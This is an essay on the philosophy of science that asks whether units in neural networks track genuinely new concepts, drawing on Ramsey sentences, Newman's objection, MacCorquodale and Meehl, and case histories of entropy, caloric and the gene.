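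The theory doesn't have to be scientific. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis applies his method to common-sense psychology, which he counts as a theory even though it belongs to folk science. On this view, words like "pain" also get their meaning from a theory, but one that nearly everyone already holds. A feature that tracked signs of pain would then depend on a theory without being new to anybody.

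### Newman's objection

A Ramsey sentence may have much less content than it seems to. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can learn only the structure of the world from physics. Newman replied that any collection of things can be given any structure if there are enough of them. For example, the claim that some relation puts four things in a line is true of any four things, since there are 24 ways to order them.

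Later philosophers applied the objection to Ramsey sentences. If a theory already gets its observable consequences right, its Ramsey sentence adds little except a claim about how many things exist. In the toy theory, the set of rubbed rods fits the laws whenever every rubbed rod attracts paper. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true exactly when every rubbed rod attracts paper. It does not imply that anything inside a rod explains the attraction.

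Claims about features can be empty in the same way. Suppose researchers say they have used a unit to discover a property of tumours that is present on every slide that activates the unit, and only in patients whose cancer returns. If any list of slides counts as a property, they have reported only a correlation, namely that the cancer returned in every patient whose slide activated the unit.

One reply is to restrict the variable *X* to natural properties, so that arbitrary lists and predicates like "grue" don't count. Lewis later suggested such a restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, related arguments by Hilary Putnam remain a severe problem for Lewis's definitions without it. The restriction seems reasonable, but it is hard to apply to an unfamiliar feature, because researchers are usually still trying to find out whether the feature tracks a natural property.

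A more useful reply is to include richer terms in the old vocabulary and keep their meanings fixed. The philosopher John Winnie had proved that theories always have more than one realization, but his proof let some old terms apply to different unobservable things than they had before. Lewis answered that a term like "bigger than" should keep its ordinary meaning whatever it is applied to. "Causes" should keep its meaning too. Suppose the toy theory says that rubbing a rod causes it to have *X*, and that having *X* causes it to attract paper. *X* then can't just be membership in a list of rods, since being on a list doesn't cause a rod to attract paper. Researchers can also test causal claims by intervening, which they can't easily do with the claim that a property is natural.

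One can also accept Newman's conclusion. Carnap treated theoretical entities as mathematical objects connected to observable events, so he had less to give up by accepting it. Someone who only wants accurate predictions could accept it too, but would have to drop the claim to have discovered a new property of tumours.

### Summaries of data and posited entities

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they explained behaviour using "drives" and "habits" that nobody could see. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) argued that such terms were used in two different ways. An *intervening variable* summarises observed relationships, while a *hypothetical construct* refers to a supposed thing or process that nobody has observed.

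Their examples from physics are electrical resistance and the electron. If 12 volts produce a current of 2 amperes in a wire, its resistance is 12/2 = 6 ohms. We can use this to predict the current at a given voltage without positing anything inside the wire. Electrons, however, are assumed to exist, and statements about electrons mean more than the observations that support them.

MacCorquodale and Meehl give three signs that a term is an intervening variable. It can be fully defined in terms of observed quantities, its value can be found by grouping terms in an equation that fits the data, and statements about it are correct whenever the observed laws are. A hypothetical construct lacks these signs. For example, the theory that gases consist of small moving particles implies that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but this law could be true even if there were no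 particles.

The choice of intervening variables can be quite arbitrary. The psychologist Clark Hull defined "habit strength" as a product of four factors, which depended on the number of rewards, their size, their delay and the timing of the stimulus. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that the factors could be grouped in 15 different ways that would all fit the data equally well, so convenience is the only reason to prefer one grouping over another.

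By these tests, the activity of an autoencoder unit is an intervening variable, since it is calculated from the network's activations. Anyone who accepts the activations and the formula must accept the result. If two training runs divide the same activations into different units, both sets may be acceptable summaries, like the different groupings of Hull's factors. Claiming that a unit reflects some hidden state of a tumour introduces a hypothetical construct, and the claim could be false even if every number is correct.

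Researchers can easily introduce a term as shorthand and then use it as if it named a real thing. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of libido, which psychoanalysts might introduce as a general name for sexual needs but then describe as something that flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. These explanations require something that behaves like a fluid, although the nervous system has no channels to carry it. The same could happen with the name "early sign of disease" if a researcher introduced it as shorthand and then explained a patient's relapse by saying that the early sign was present.

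MacCorquodale and Meehl did not object to positing things that nobody had observed. They asked scientists to state such assumptions openly and make sure they are compatible with what is known in neighbouring sciences, which for a tumour feature would include cell biology.

The distinction does not match the verdicts exactly. An intervening variable with a short formula is a composition, but a posited entity doesn't always require a new theory. For example, "living creature too small to see" describes a posited entity in existing words.

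### Testing a construct through a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered how to test for a posited psychological trait when there is nothing to compare it with directly. A test of typing speed can be compared with how fast people type, but a trait such as anxiety has no equally good standard. They called this a problem of *construct validity*, which they held must be investigated whenever no accepted standard fully defines what a test is supposed to measure. A feature that matches no known concept also lacks such a standard.

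Their solution was to place the trait in a network of laws that connect it to other traits and to things people can observe. The laws help define the trait, and they also yield predictions. The more of these predictions are right, the better the evidence that the trait exists and that the test measures it.

Suppose researchers think a tumour unit measures how much fat the cancer cells take up. They also believe that cells need a certain protein to take up fat, that taking up more fat makes tumours grow faster, and that a certain drug blocks fat uptake. Tumours with high readings should then contain more of the protein and grow faster on scans, and the drug should lower the readings. Each prediction concerns a different kind of observation, so confirming all three would be much stronger evidence than another correlation with survival.

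If the prediction about the protein failed, the unit might not measure fat uptake, the law about the protein might be wrong, or the experiment might have gone wrong. The failure alone would not show which, but the other two predictions could help. If both succeeded, it would make sense to check the protein measurements and the law before rejecting the unit as a measure of fat uptake.

The test is weakest for the most unfamiliar features. Researchers need some idea of what a unit measures before they can make predictions about it. A network of only one or two laws may also have several realizations, as the first version of the theory about rods did.

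### Boge's stand-ins for concepts

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) argues that neural networks may already be using concepts that scientists lack, or something close to them, and that this is a problem for science. Boge doesn't think that current networks have concepts in the full sense. He defines a concept as a fairly stable mental representation that its owner can revise, combine with other concepts and use when the thing it represents is absent. A *functional concept proxy* is something in a network that has the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in all.

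Researchers found units in an image generator that were active where it drew trees. The more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the generator drew. Within that task, the units functioned as a concept of trees. Other units in such generators produced meaningless smudges. Boge argues that if a network connects beds with greyish-violet smudges as readily as with other parts of a bedroom, it has probably learned only which patterns of pixels occur together.

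He also describes two examples from physics. In the first, a network learned to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. Researchers then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from other measurements, no longer helped to distinguish collisions that produced the particle from those that didn't. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, its performance fell that far only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered. In the second example, a network called SciNet learned to predict the motion of a damped pendulum through three internal units. One unit tracked the damping constant in the physicists' equation, one tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active.

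Boge worries that a network might succeed because it relies on features that are real and general but that no scientist has a concept for. Predictions would then improve while scientists fell behind in understanding them. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem. It is the opposite of the problem named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from his trainer.

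People already knew all the concepts in these examples. The examples suggest that networks can develop stand-ins for concepts without being given them, but not that any network has developed one for a concept scientists lack. Boge says a network could easily do this. He also notes that SciNet's units were easy to interpret only because the researchers already knew which quantities to compare them with.

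SciNet's units may not have needed a theory at all. Someone who knew nothing about mechanics could use a stopwatch to measure how fast the pendulum swings and how quickly its swings die away. If *ω* is the rate of swinging in radians per second and the size of the swings shrinks in proportion to e^(−*γt*), then

damping constant / mass = 2*γ*

spring constant / mass = *ω*² + *γ*²

Both constants, divided by the mass, are short formulas in observable quantities. They are intervening variables by MacCorquodale and Meehl's tests, so the units that track them are compositions.

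The particle's mass is a better example of dependence on theory. In units where the speed of light is 1, physicists can work out the mass of a particle that has decayed from the energies and momenta of what it decayed into:

mass² = (total energy)² − (total momentum)²

This formula is also short, but relativity and the conservation laws are the reason for choosing it over other combinations of the same measurements and for treating the result as a mass. The reconstructed mass therefore passes Sneed's test for a theoretical term. The experiment shows that a network can depend on this kind of information without being given the laws. It is weaker evidence that some part of the network stands for mass, because the researchers changed the data and not the network. Boge predicts that switching off the right units would have had the same effect.

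His definition is also harder to apply to concepts that people lack, because it compares part of a network with a mental representation that nobody has in these cases. Boge allows for tasks at which a network succeeds and people, with their current concepts, do not. For such tasks, that part of the network would have to be compared with a concept that people might have one day. This comes close to saying that something in the network plays the role needed for success. That claim is open to Newman's objection, since any pattern of activity that separates right answers from wrong ones might fit it. A stronger claim would need interventions on the network, and laws about whatever the feature corresponds to outside it.

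Even a genuine stand-in might not give scientists much understanding. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that showing a network uses certain information helps explain the network, but doesn't necessarily give people a representation they can use to reason about the world. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, similarly argues that a network's predictions can explain a phenomenon to scientists only if the network contains an explanation, and that scientists typically don't know whether it does. He accepts that they can still use networks to find information that helps them build an explanation.

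Scientists have worked this way with much simpler tools. In the 1880s the physicist Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, using two whole numbers and a constant he fitted to measurements. The formula made accurate predictions, but it didn't explain what the whole numbers stood for. Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained them in 1913, using concepts Rydberg did not have. Bohr later said the formula had greatly influenced him.

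## Entropy, a quantity that needed a new law

Unlike Rydberg's formula, entropy came after the law that explained it. In an 1854 paper, later reprinted in his collection *The Mechanical Theory of Heat*, the German physicist Rudolf Clausius argued from a new law that a certain quantity must exist, and worked out how to calculate it only at the end.

### Carnot's engine and the caloric theory

In 1783 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. Scientists organised the study of heat around this idea for about 70 years, according to *A History of Thermodynamics* (Saslow, 2020).

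In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* to work out how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. He relied on the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, which can't be created or destroyed. He supposed that caloric drives an engine by flowing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, much as falling water drives a mill wheel, and that none of it is lost on the way. He then imagined a reversible engine, which can also run backwards and use work to return the caloric to the boiler.

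Saslow illustrates Carnot's argument with two reversible engines that work between the same temperatures and each take in 10 units of heat. If the first produces 3 units of work and the second produces 2, the first can drive the second backwards. All the caloric returns to the boiler, and 1 unit of work is left over, produced from nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible, so all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must be equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or anything else.

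In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw that Carnot's result could define temperature without relying on any particular material. On his first scale, a unit of heat falling by one degree always yields the same amount of work. But as Saslow explains, Carnot's result only puts temperatures in order, and infinitely many scales preserve that order. Kelvin's first scale was a logarithm of the gas thermometer's and put absolute zero at minus infinity. By 1851 he had changed to the scale now named after him, which agrees with an ideal gas thermometer and has its zero at about −273 °C.

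Meanwhile, James Joule had shown that stirring a liquid warms it in proportion to the work done, so heat could not be a fluid that is never created. Clausius accepted this in 1850 and held that an engine turns part of its heat into work and passes only the rest to the condenser. Carnot's proof then fails, because a better engine's extra work might come from the heat that doesn't reach the condenser. Clausius rescued Carnot's conclusion with a new principle, that heat can't pass from a colder body to a warmer one unless something else changes too. If one reversible engine were better than another, it could drive the other backwards, and the only overall result would be that heat had moved from cold to hot. This principle is a form of the second law of thermodynamics, the first being the conservation of energy.

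The correction changed which quantities balance. Take a reversible engine that runs between 400 K and 300 K and absorbs 400 joules of heat. In Carnot's theory, it releases all 400 joules to the condenser. In Clausius's, it releases 300 joules and does 100 joules of work. Dividing each of Clausius's amounts of heat by its temperature gives 400/400 = 1 on the way in and 300/300 = 1 on the way out. Carnot's figures give 1 and about 1.33. A physicist who believed in caloric could easily have done the division, but the results would not have matched, and heat already seemed to balance.

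### Clausius's equivalence value

Schulman (2023), in *The Discovery of Entropy and its Significance*, summarises the argument of Clausius's 1854 paper. In outline, a reversible engine turns some heat into work and lets some other heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Running the engine backwards undoes both changes, so either change can make up for the reverse of the other. Clausius looked for a number to assign to each change, its "equivalence value", such that the two values always cancel.

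The value of producing heat *Q* from work must be proportional to *Q* and can otherwise depend only on the temperature *t*, so he wrote it as *Q* · *f*(*t*). Turning heat into work has the opposite sign. The value of letting heat *Q* pass from temperature *t*₁ to *t*₂ is *Q* · *F*(*t*₁, *t*₂). By combining two engines, he showed that

*F*(*t*₁, *t*₂) = *f*(*t*₂) − *f*(*t*₁)

Heat that passes from one body to another therefore counts as if it had turned into work at the first temperature and back into heat at the second. This left one unknown function, which Clausius wrote as *f* = 1/*T*, so each quantity of heat *Q* contributes *Q*/*T*. A cycle returns the engine to its starting state. If heat received by the surroundings counts as positive, the contributions add up to zero when the cycle is reversible, and otherwise their total is always greater than zero.

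*T* was still an unknown function of temperature. To find it, Clausius assumed that a gas expanding at constant temperature absorbs only as much heat as it uses to do work. This gave *T* = 273 + *t*, where *t* is the temperature in degrees Celsius and *T* is the absolute temperature. He called the assumption very probable, but said readers who doubted it could keep treating *T* as undetermined.

Without that assumption, his theorem is very close to a Ramsey sentence: there is some function *T* of temperature, the same for every substance, such that *Q*/*T* adds up to zero around every reversible cycle. Before anyone knew how to calculate the quantity, the law stated the condition it had to satisfy.

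If the total is zero around every closed path, then every reversible path from one state to another must give the same total. The total therefore measures a change in some property of the body. In 1865 Clausius, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations of the Mechanical Heat Theory*, called this property *S* and defined it by

d*S* = d*Q*/*T*

for reversible changes. He named it entropy, from a Greek word for transformation. The paper ends with two laws for the whole universe, that its energy is constant and that its entropy "strives toward a maximum".

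After the theorem but before he named entropy, Clausius expressed the second law using another new quantity, disgregation, which measured how far apart a body's particles were (Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti, 2015). Physicists later stopped using disgregation.

### One mole of gas

An ideal gas shows why dividing by temperature helps. When one mole of it changes slightly and reversibly, it absorbs the heat

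d*Q* = *C* d*T* + (*RT*/*V*) d*V*

where *V* is the volume, *C* is the heat capacity at constant volume and *R* is 8.314 joules per kelvin. The first term is the heat that warms the gas, and the second is the heat that pays for the work it does in expanding.

If the gas doubles its volume at 300 K, it absorbs *RT* ln 2 = 8.314 × 300 × 0.693, or about 1,729 joules. It can also reach the same final state if it is warmed to 600 K at its original volume, doubles its volume at that temperature, and is then cooled back to 300 K. The cooling removes as much heat as the warming supplied, but the expansion at 600 K absorbs about 3,458 joules. The gas absorbs twice as much net heat by the second route, though both routes have the same start and finish, so it doesn't "contain" a definite amount of heat.

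Dividing by *T* gives

d*Q*/*T* = *C* d*T*/*T* + *R* d*V*/*V*

The first term now involves only temperature and the second only volume, so the order in which they change no longer matters. If *C* is constant, the total is

Δ*S* = *C* ln(*T*₂/*T*₁) + *R* ln(*V*₂/*V*₁)

Both routes give *R* ln 2 = 5.76 joules per kelvin, since 1,729/300 and 3,458/600 are equal and the warming and cooling again cancel.

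A third route involves no heat. If someone removes a partition and lets the gas rush into an empty space of the same size, the gas does no work and ends up at 300 K again. Its entropy still rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin, because it reaches the same final state as on the other two routes. The sum of d*Q*/*T* equals the change in entropy only along a reversible path, so one has to calculate the change along a reversible path between the same two states.

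Clausius used this kind of expansion as an example in 1854. When a vessel of air suddenly opens into an empty one, the air as a whole keeps all its heat, but compressing it back to its old volume always turns work into heat. In the slow expansion at 300 K, the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, but in the sudden one they lose none, so the total entropy rises.

### Whether entropy is a composition

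Suppose a network trained on measurements of one ideal gas has a unit that tracks entropy. Researchers using the vocabulary of 1840 could explain all of the unit's variance by regressing it on the logarithm of volume and the logarithm of temperature, with temperature measured from the gas thermometer's zero. Because the formula is short, the unit would count as a composition under the decomposition test.

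That verdict is accurate for the data, but the data give no reason to single out this formula. For helium, whose heat capacity *C* is 3*R*/2, multiplying d*Q* by *V*^(2/3) also gives a total that does not depend on the path, namely the change in *C* · *T* · *V*^(2/3). Someone who had studied only helium could have chosen it instead. For nitrogen at room temperature, the power of *V* must be about 2/5, whereas dividing by *T* works for both gases. Mathematically, any substance whose state depends on just two quantities has some factor that works. The second law adds that a single function of temperature works for every substance.

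The gas formula does not extend to other substances. When a mole of ice melts at 273 K, it absorbs about 6,010 joules, so its entropy rises by 6,010/273, or about 22 joules per kelvin. The gas formula would give a fall of 0.7 joules per kelvin, because the temperature stays the same and the volume shrinks by about 8%. One could write separate formulas for ice, steam and each metal, but the list would never end, and no one could explain in the old vocabulary why the formulas belonged together.

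The formula also doesn't determine the direction in which processes occur. If 1,200 joules of heat pass from a large block at 400 K to another at 300 K, the hotter block loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cooler one gains 4, so the total rises by 1. If the heat flowed back unaided, the total would fall by 1. Energy would be conserved either way, but heat flows unaided only from the hotter block to the cooler one. A formula for the gas's entropy gives the value in each state but doesn't rule out a decrease.

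The Scottish engineer William Rankine, a contemporary of Clausius, had much of the mathematics without this law. He introduced a "thermodynamic function" that the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs later treated as the same thing as entropy. Saslow thinks Rankine's function was incomplete, and reports that Rankine believed it would decrease over time, whereas Clausius's entropy increases. Even if Gibbs was right to equate the two, Rankine still lacked the law, which was the most important thing Clausius used entropy for.

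Measuring entropy depends on the second law too. Saslow remarks that no "entroscope" measures it directly. To find how much entropy a solid gains as it warms, chemists measure the heat it absorbs in small steps, divide each amount by the absolute temperature and add up the results. They can treat the total as a property of the solid only if it doesn't depend on the route between the starting and final states, which the second law guarantees. For boiling water, they can divide the heat absorbed, about 40,700 joules per mole, by 373 K, or multiply the rate at which vapour pressure rises with temperature by the increase in volume. Both methods give about 109 joules per kelvin per mole, but the vapour-pressure method uses an equation derived from the second law. Entropy therefore seems to meet Sneed's criterion for a theoretical term.

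The physicist Arthur Lunn found this unsatisfactory. He observed that measurements of heat had already made thermal energy familiar, whereas entropy was introduced by theorem and definition.

Relative to the physics of 1840, entropy was a category that required new theory. But researchers could have discovered this only from data that covered several substances and included some irreversible processes. Data on one ideal gas, or on reversible changes alone, would have given them no evidence of what the formula left out.

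### Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon

Clausius's definition gives changes in entropy without explaining what the particles of a body are doing. In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy with the number of ways, Ω, in which the particles can be arranged without changing the body's overall state. In modern notation,

*S* = *k* ln Ω

where *k* is a constant. When a gas of *N* particles doubles its volume, each particle has twice as many places to be, so Ω grows by a factor of 2ᴺ. The entropy rises by *Nk* ln 2. For one mole, *Nk* equals *R*, so the answer is again 5.76 joules per kelvin, though the calculation mentions neither heat nor engines.

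This account explained the law and also changed it, making a decrease in entropy extremely unlikely instead of impossible. Ten particles will all be in the original half of the container about once in every thousand observations. For a mole of gas, the chance is 1 in 2ᴺ with *N* around 6 × 10²³, so nobody will ever see it happen.

Gibbs allowed the arrangements to have different probabilities *p*ᵢ:

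*S* = −*k* Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If all Ω arrangements are equally probable, Gibbs's sum reduces to Boltzmann's formula. But the two can give different results when a gas is changing. If physicists track the exact probability of every arrangement in an isolated gas, the laws of mechanics keep Gibbs's sum constant, even while the gas expands into an empty space. To recover the increase in entropy, they have to ignore some detail, for instance by grouping arrangements that no measurement could tell apart.

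In 1948 Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, used almost the same formula to measure uncertainty about a message:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has an entropy of about 226 bits in this sense. Warming the pack raises its thermodynamic entropy but doesn't change the uncertainty about the order of the cards.

The laws of entropy make it harder than the formulas do to say that Clausius, Boltzmann and Gibbs were all describing one quantity. Boltzmann's quantity reproduces Clausius's numbers and very nearly obeys his laws. Lewis lets a term name whatever comes closest to fitting a slightly mistaken theory, so it is reasonable to say that Boltzmann found out what entropy had been all along. Gibbs's version is better seen as a family of closely related quantities, one for each choice of how much detail to ignore.

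Shannon's entropy is a different concept from physical entropy, though a test that compared only formulas would miss the difference. It applies to messages and card games, which don't need to have a temperature, and no general law makes it increase. It coincides with the physical quantity only when the uncertainty is about how particles are arranged. For example, doubling the volume of a gas adds one bit of uncertainty per particle, about which half it is in. At *k* ln 2 per bit, a mole of gas gains 5.76 joules per kelvin.

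### Caloric as a control

Entropy's dependence on a theory is not in itself evidence that entropy is real, because caloric depended on a theory too. The word "caloric" got its meaning from the laws that caloric was conserved, that it flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and that it could be hidden in melting ice without warming it. Physicists measured caloric by mixing things at different temperatures and assuming that none of it was lost.

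Caloric theory also had successes. Laplace used it to correct Newton's theory of sound, which had given too low a speed. As late as 1849, Kelvin's brother James used Carnot's theory, which assumed that heat is conserved, to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. Saslow reports that Kelvin tested this at 16.8 atmospheres and measured a drop of 0.232 °F, compared with a predicted 0.227 °F.

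Friction was the main difficulty for the caloric theory. Around 1800 Count Rumford and Humphry Davy produced heat by rubbing, but supporters of caloric could reply that bodies held a vast supply of it and rubbing released a little. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz objected that if friction only moved a conserved fluid around, one surface should cool while the other warmed. Kelvin gave up caloric in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1851), arguing that the heat produced by friction in moving fluids was enough to show that heat is not a substance.

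The caloric theory had predicted so much because some of its uses did not depend on the false part. When hot and cold water mix, hardly any heat turns into work or comes from it, so heat is very nearly conserved. The freezing-point prediction depended on Carnot's result about reversible engines, which Clausius later derived without caloric.

Lewis's approach would still allow "caloric" to name whatever came closest to fitting. In mixing experiments, that would be heat. In a reversible engine, it would be entropy, since the engine in the earlier example takes in 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and releases the same amount, as Carnot thought it did with caloric. Because neither quantity fits both uses, and friction produces more of each, it is simpler to conclude that the word named nothing.

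A network trained only on mixing experiments might well have a unit that tracked "caloric gained". The unit could reappear in every retraining, predict new mixtures accurately and be easy to teach to a chemist of 1800. It would summarize the measurements well, but the claim that it measured the amount of a conserved fluid would be false. Showing this would take a different kind of experiment, such as warming the water by stirring it, because more mixing experiments would fit the claim just as well.

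## The gene, a name that came before its theory

Clausius formulated the law of entropy before he coined the word, but biologists used the word "gene" for decades before they knew what a gene was made of. Once they knew, they found that the word covered several things they could not distinguish in earlier experiments.

### Mendel's ratios

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed pea varieties that differed in one clear trait, such as round or wrinkled seeds. The first cross gave only round seeds, but wrinkled seeds reappeared when the plants grown from these seeds fertilised themselves. *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel* (Abbott and Fairbanks, 2016), a translation of his 1866 paper, reports 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Six other pairs of traits gave ratios between 2.8 and 3.2 to 1.

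Mendel's explanation was that a hybrid makes two kinds of egg cell and two kinds of pollen cell, *A* and *a*, in equal numbers, and that they combine at random. The four combinations, *AA*, *Aa*, *aA* and *aa*, are therefore equally common. Any seed with at least one *A* is round, so three in four are round.

This also implied that round seeds that look alike can differ. One in three should have received *A* from both the egg cell and the pollen and have only round descendants, while the others should be hybrids again. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds, and 193 of them bred true. The theory predicted about 188. He also crossed plants that were hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour with plants from wrinkled, green seeds. If the hybrids made four kinds of egg cell equally often, four kinds of seed should be equally common. He got 31 round yellow, 26 round green, 27 wrinkled yellow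 and 26 wrinkled green.

He was much less definite about what made the cells different, and suggested differing "elements" in them only as a hypothesis. He wrote the pure form as *A*, not *AA*, so he may not have thought of every plant as carrying two copies of something.

Mendel's results with beans were harder to explain. After he crossed a white-flowered species with a red-flowered one, only 1 of 31 plants in the next generation had white flowers, when he would have expected about 8. He suggested that red might depend on two independent factors, which would make 1 plant in 16 white, or on three, which would make it 1 in 64. Biologists later explained many characters this way. But a count of 1 in 31 fits both numbers, and almost any ratio can be explained by adding unseen factors. Mendel admitted that his suggestion had no support beyond this count.

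### Johannsen's word

Around 1900, several botanists obtained results similar to Mendel's and drew attention to his paper. By then there were many theories about particles of heredity, including the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries's theory of "pangenes". In 1909 the Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen shortened that word to "gene" to get rid of the theory that came with it. In the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he wanted to express only the idea that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the organism.

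A breeder could use the word "gene" without knowing what a gene was. In a later paper, *Some Remarks About Units in Heredity*, Johannsen wrote of the experiments, "We have only seen Differences." A ratio of 3:1 indicates one point of difference between the parents, and 9:3:3:1 indicates two.

He therefore rejected the idea that each gene produces a character of its own. In a simplified example about stocks, a garden flower, genes *A* and *B* together produce colour, and adding *C* also makes the plant hairy. *B* and *C* without *A* have no visible effect. *C* can explain why only one of two plants with *A* and *B* is hairy, but it can't make a plant hairy by itself.

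Johannsen's word "gene" relied on some theory from the start. To infer one point of difference from a 3:1 ratio, a breeder has to assume that hybrids make the two kinds of reproductive cell equally often, so the gene depended on Mendel's law by Sneed's criterion. Johannsen avoided only assumptions about what genes are, so his gene was closer to an intervening variable than to a hypothetical construct.

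Johannsen remained cautious as others became more confident. In 1911 he dismissed as speculation the idea that particles of the chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus, carry separate parts of an organism's inheritance. In the later paper he accepted that genes were somehow bound to chromosomes, but he wondered whether they were more than local departures from a normal state. Fruit flies remain fruit flies whichever genes they lose, so he suspected that the most important part of heredity could not be divided into genes at all. Roll-Hansen (2014), in *The holist tradition in twentieth century genetics*, argues that "gene" originally meant something different from what mid-century geneticists meant by it, and that Johannsen's view gave their critics a basis for their objections.

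### Places on a line

The American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan found that fruit flies tend to inherit certain traits together. He explained this by proposing that the genes for them lie on the same chromosome. Chromosomes come in pairs, and the members of a pair exchange pieces when reproductive cells form. *100 years of the theory of the gene* (Liu, 2026) describes how Morgan's group used the frequency of these exchanges to measure the distance between genes, since an exchange is more likely to separate genes that are farther apart.

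In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used such frequencies to draw the first genetic map. Exchanges separated the genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes in 29.7% of cases, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0%. If the genes lie on a line with vermilion in the middle, the figure for white eyes and miniature wings should be close to the sum, 32.7%, and Sturtevant found 33.7%.

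Johannsen's definition does not require the frequencies to add up. If the third frequency had been 10%, no arrangement of the genes on a line would have fitted. The map also summarised the data compactly, because five genes form ten pairs but have only four gaps between neighbours.

Over longer distances the figures did not add up so well. The frequency for vermilion eyes and rudimentary wings was 26.9%, so white eyes and rudimentary wings should have given 56.6%, but the figure was only 45.2%. The likely reason is that two exchanges between the same pair of genes cancel out. If exchanges in two neighbouring stretches are independent, with frequencies *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined frequency is

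*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*r*₁*r*₂ = 0.297 + 0.269 − 2 × 0.297 × 0.269 ≈ 0.406

The observed figure is between 40.6% and 56.6%, as expected if one exchange makes another nearby less likely. Later experiments confirmed this effect.

A gene now had a position as well as an effect, and geneticists could predict the results of crosses nobody had made, still without knowing what a gene was made of. Liu reports that in 1926 Morgan thought it was probably a protein particle. He was wrong, but the maps did not depend on his guess.

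### DNA and the code

In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum linked genes to chemistry. They studied bread mould mutants that could not grow without an extra nutrient, and found that mutations blocked particular steps in their metabolism. This led to the view that each gene is responsible for one enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction.

Three years later Oswald Avery and colleagues identified DNA as the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into harmful ones. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure. DNA has two strands, each a sequence of chemical units called bases. There are four kinds of base, and each kind pairs with only one kind on the other strand. Either strand therefore determines the other, which explains how a gene can be copied. Errors in copying explain how it can mutate.

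Biologists still had to find out how a sequence of bases specifies a protein, a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acid. Two bases allow only 4² = 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, but three allow 64. In 1961 Crick and co-workers showed that the cell reads bases in threes from a fixed starting point, and Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei matched the first triplet to its amino acid. By 1967 biologists had worked out what all 64 triplets mean.

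With the genetic code, biologists could predict a protein from a sequence without breeding anything. They could also predict the effects of different mutations. Replacing one base usually changes at most one amino acid, whereas deleting one shifts every triplet that follows.

The code also made it possible to identify Mendel's *a*. In 1990 Madan Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that wrinkled peas have about 800 extra bases in the gene for an enzyme that helps make starch. The seeds contain more sugar and less starch, take up more water as they grow, and shrivel when they dry.

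### Benzer's three units

Classical geneticists had treated the gene as a unit that had a single function, mutated as a whole, and moved as a whole when chromosomes exchanged segments. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer tested this with mutants of a virus that infects bacteria. The mutants could multiply in one bacterial strain but not in another.

To test function, he infected bacteria of the resistant strain with two mutant viruses at once. The viruses multiplied only if their damage was in different functional units, because each could then supply what the other lacked.

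To test for exchange, he let two mutants multiply together in the other strain and then moved their offspring to the resistant one. Only viruses that had regained an undamaged sequence through an exchange could grow there, so he could detect extremely rare exchanges. Two mutants damaged in the same functional unit could still produce normal offspring, so exchanges must occur inside the unit.

Benzer concluded that one word was no longer enough and proposed three.

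| Unit | How to identify it | Size, as now understood |
|---|---|---|
| Cistron | Two mutants damaged in it cannot make up for each other | Often hundreds or thousands of bases |
| Recon | The smallest piece that an exchange can separate from its neighbours | One base pair |
| Muton | The smallest piece whose alteration causes a mutation | One base pair |

The older definition was reasonable given the older data. If an exchange inside a gene happens once in 10,000 offspring, a geneticist has to examine about 10,000 flies to expect one. With fewer flies, the three units would usually coincide in the data. Of the names for these units, only "cistron" came into much use, and most biologists kept saying "gene".

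### Split genes and the ENCODE project

The cistron looked like a continuous stretch of DNA that coded for one protein chain. In 1977, however, researchers found that cells often cut pieces, called introns, out of a gene's RNA copy before using it to make protein. Cells can join the remaining pieces, called exons, in different combinations, so one stretch of DNA can produce several proteins.

*What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein et al., 2007) describes how this complicated the counting of genes. For a public bet on the number of human genes, the genome database Ensembl originally defined a gene as a set of transcripts (RNA copies) connected by shared exons. If one transcript contains exons 1 and 2, another contains 2 and 3, and a third contains 3 and 4, all three belong to one gene, although the first and third share no exon. Some genes also overlap or sit inside an intron of another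 gene. In trans-splicing, cells even join RNA from different chromosomes.

The ENCODE project, which set out to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, made these complications harder to treat as exceptions. Its first results covered 1% of the genome. Most of the DNA there was copied into RNA, but known genes accounted for only about half of the processed RNA. Of 399 well-studied protein-coding regions, more than half had an additional starting point for transcription upstream of the known one, sometimes two or three genes away.

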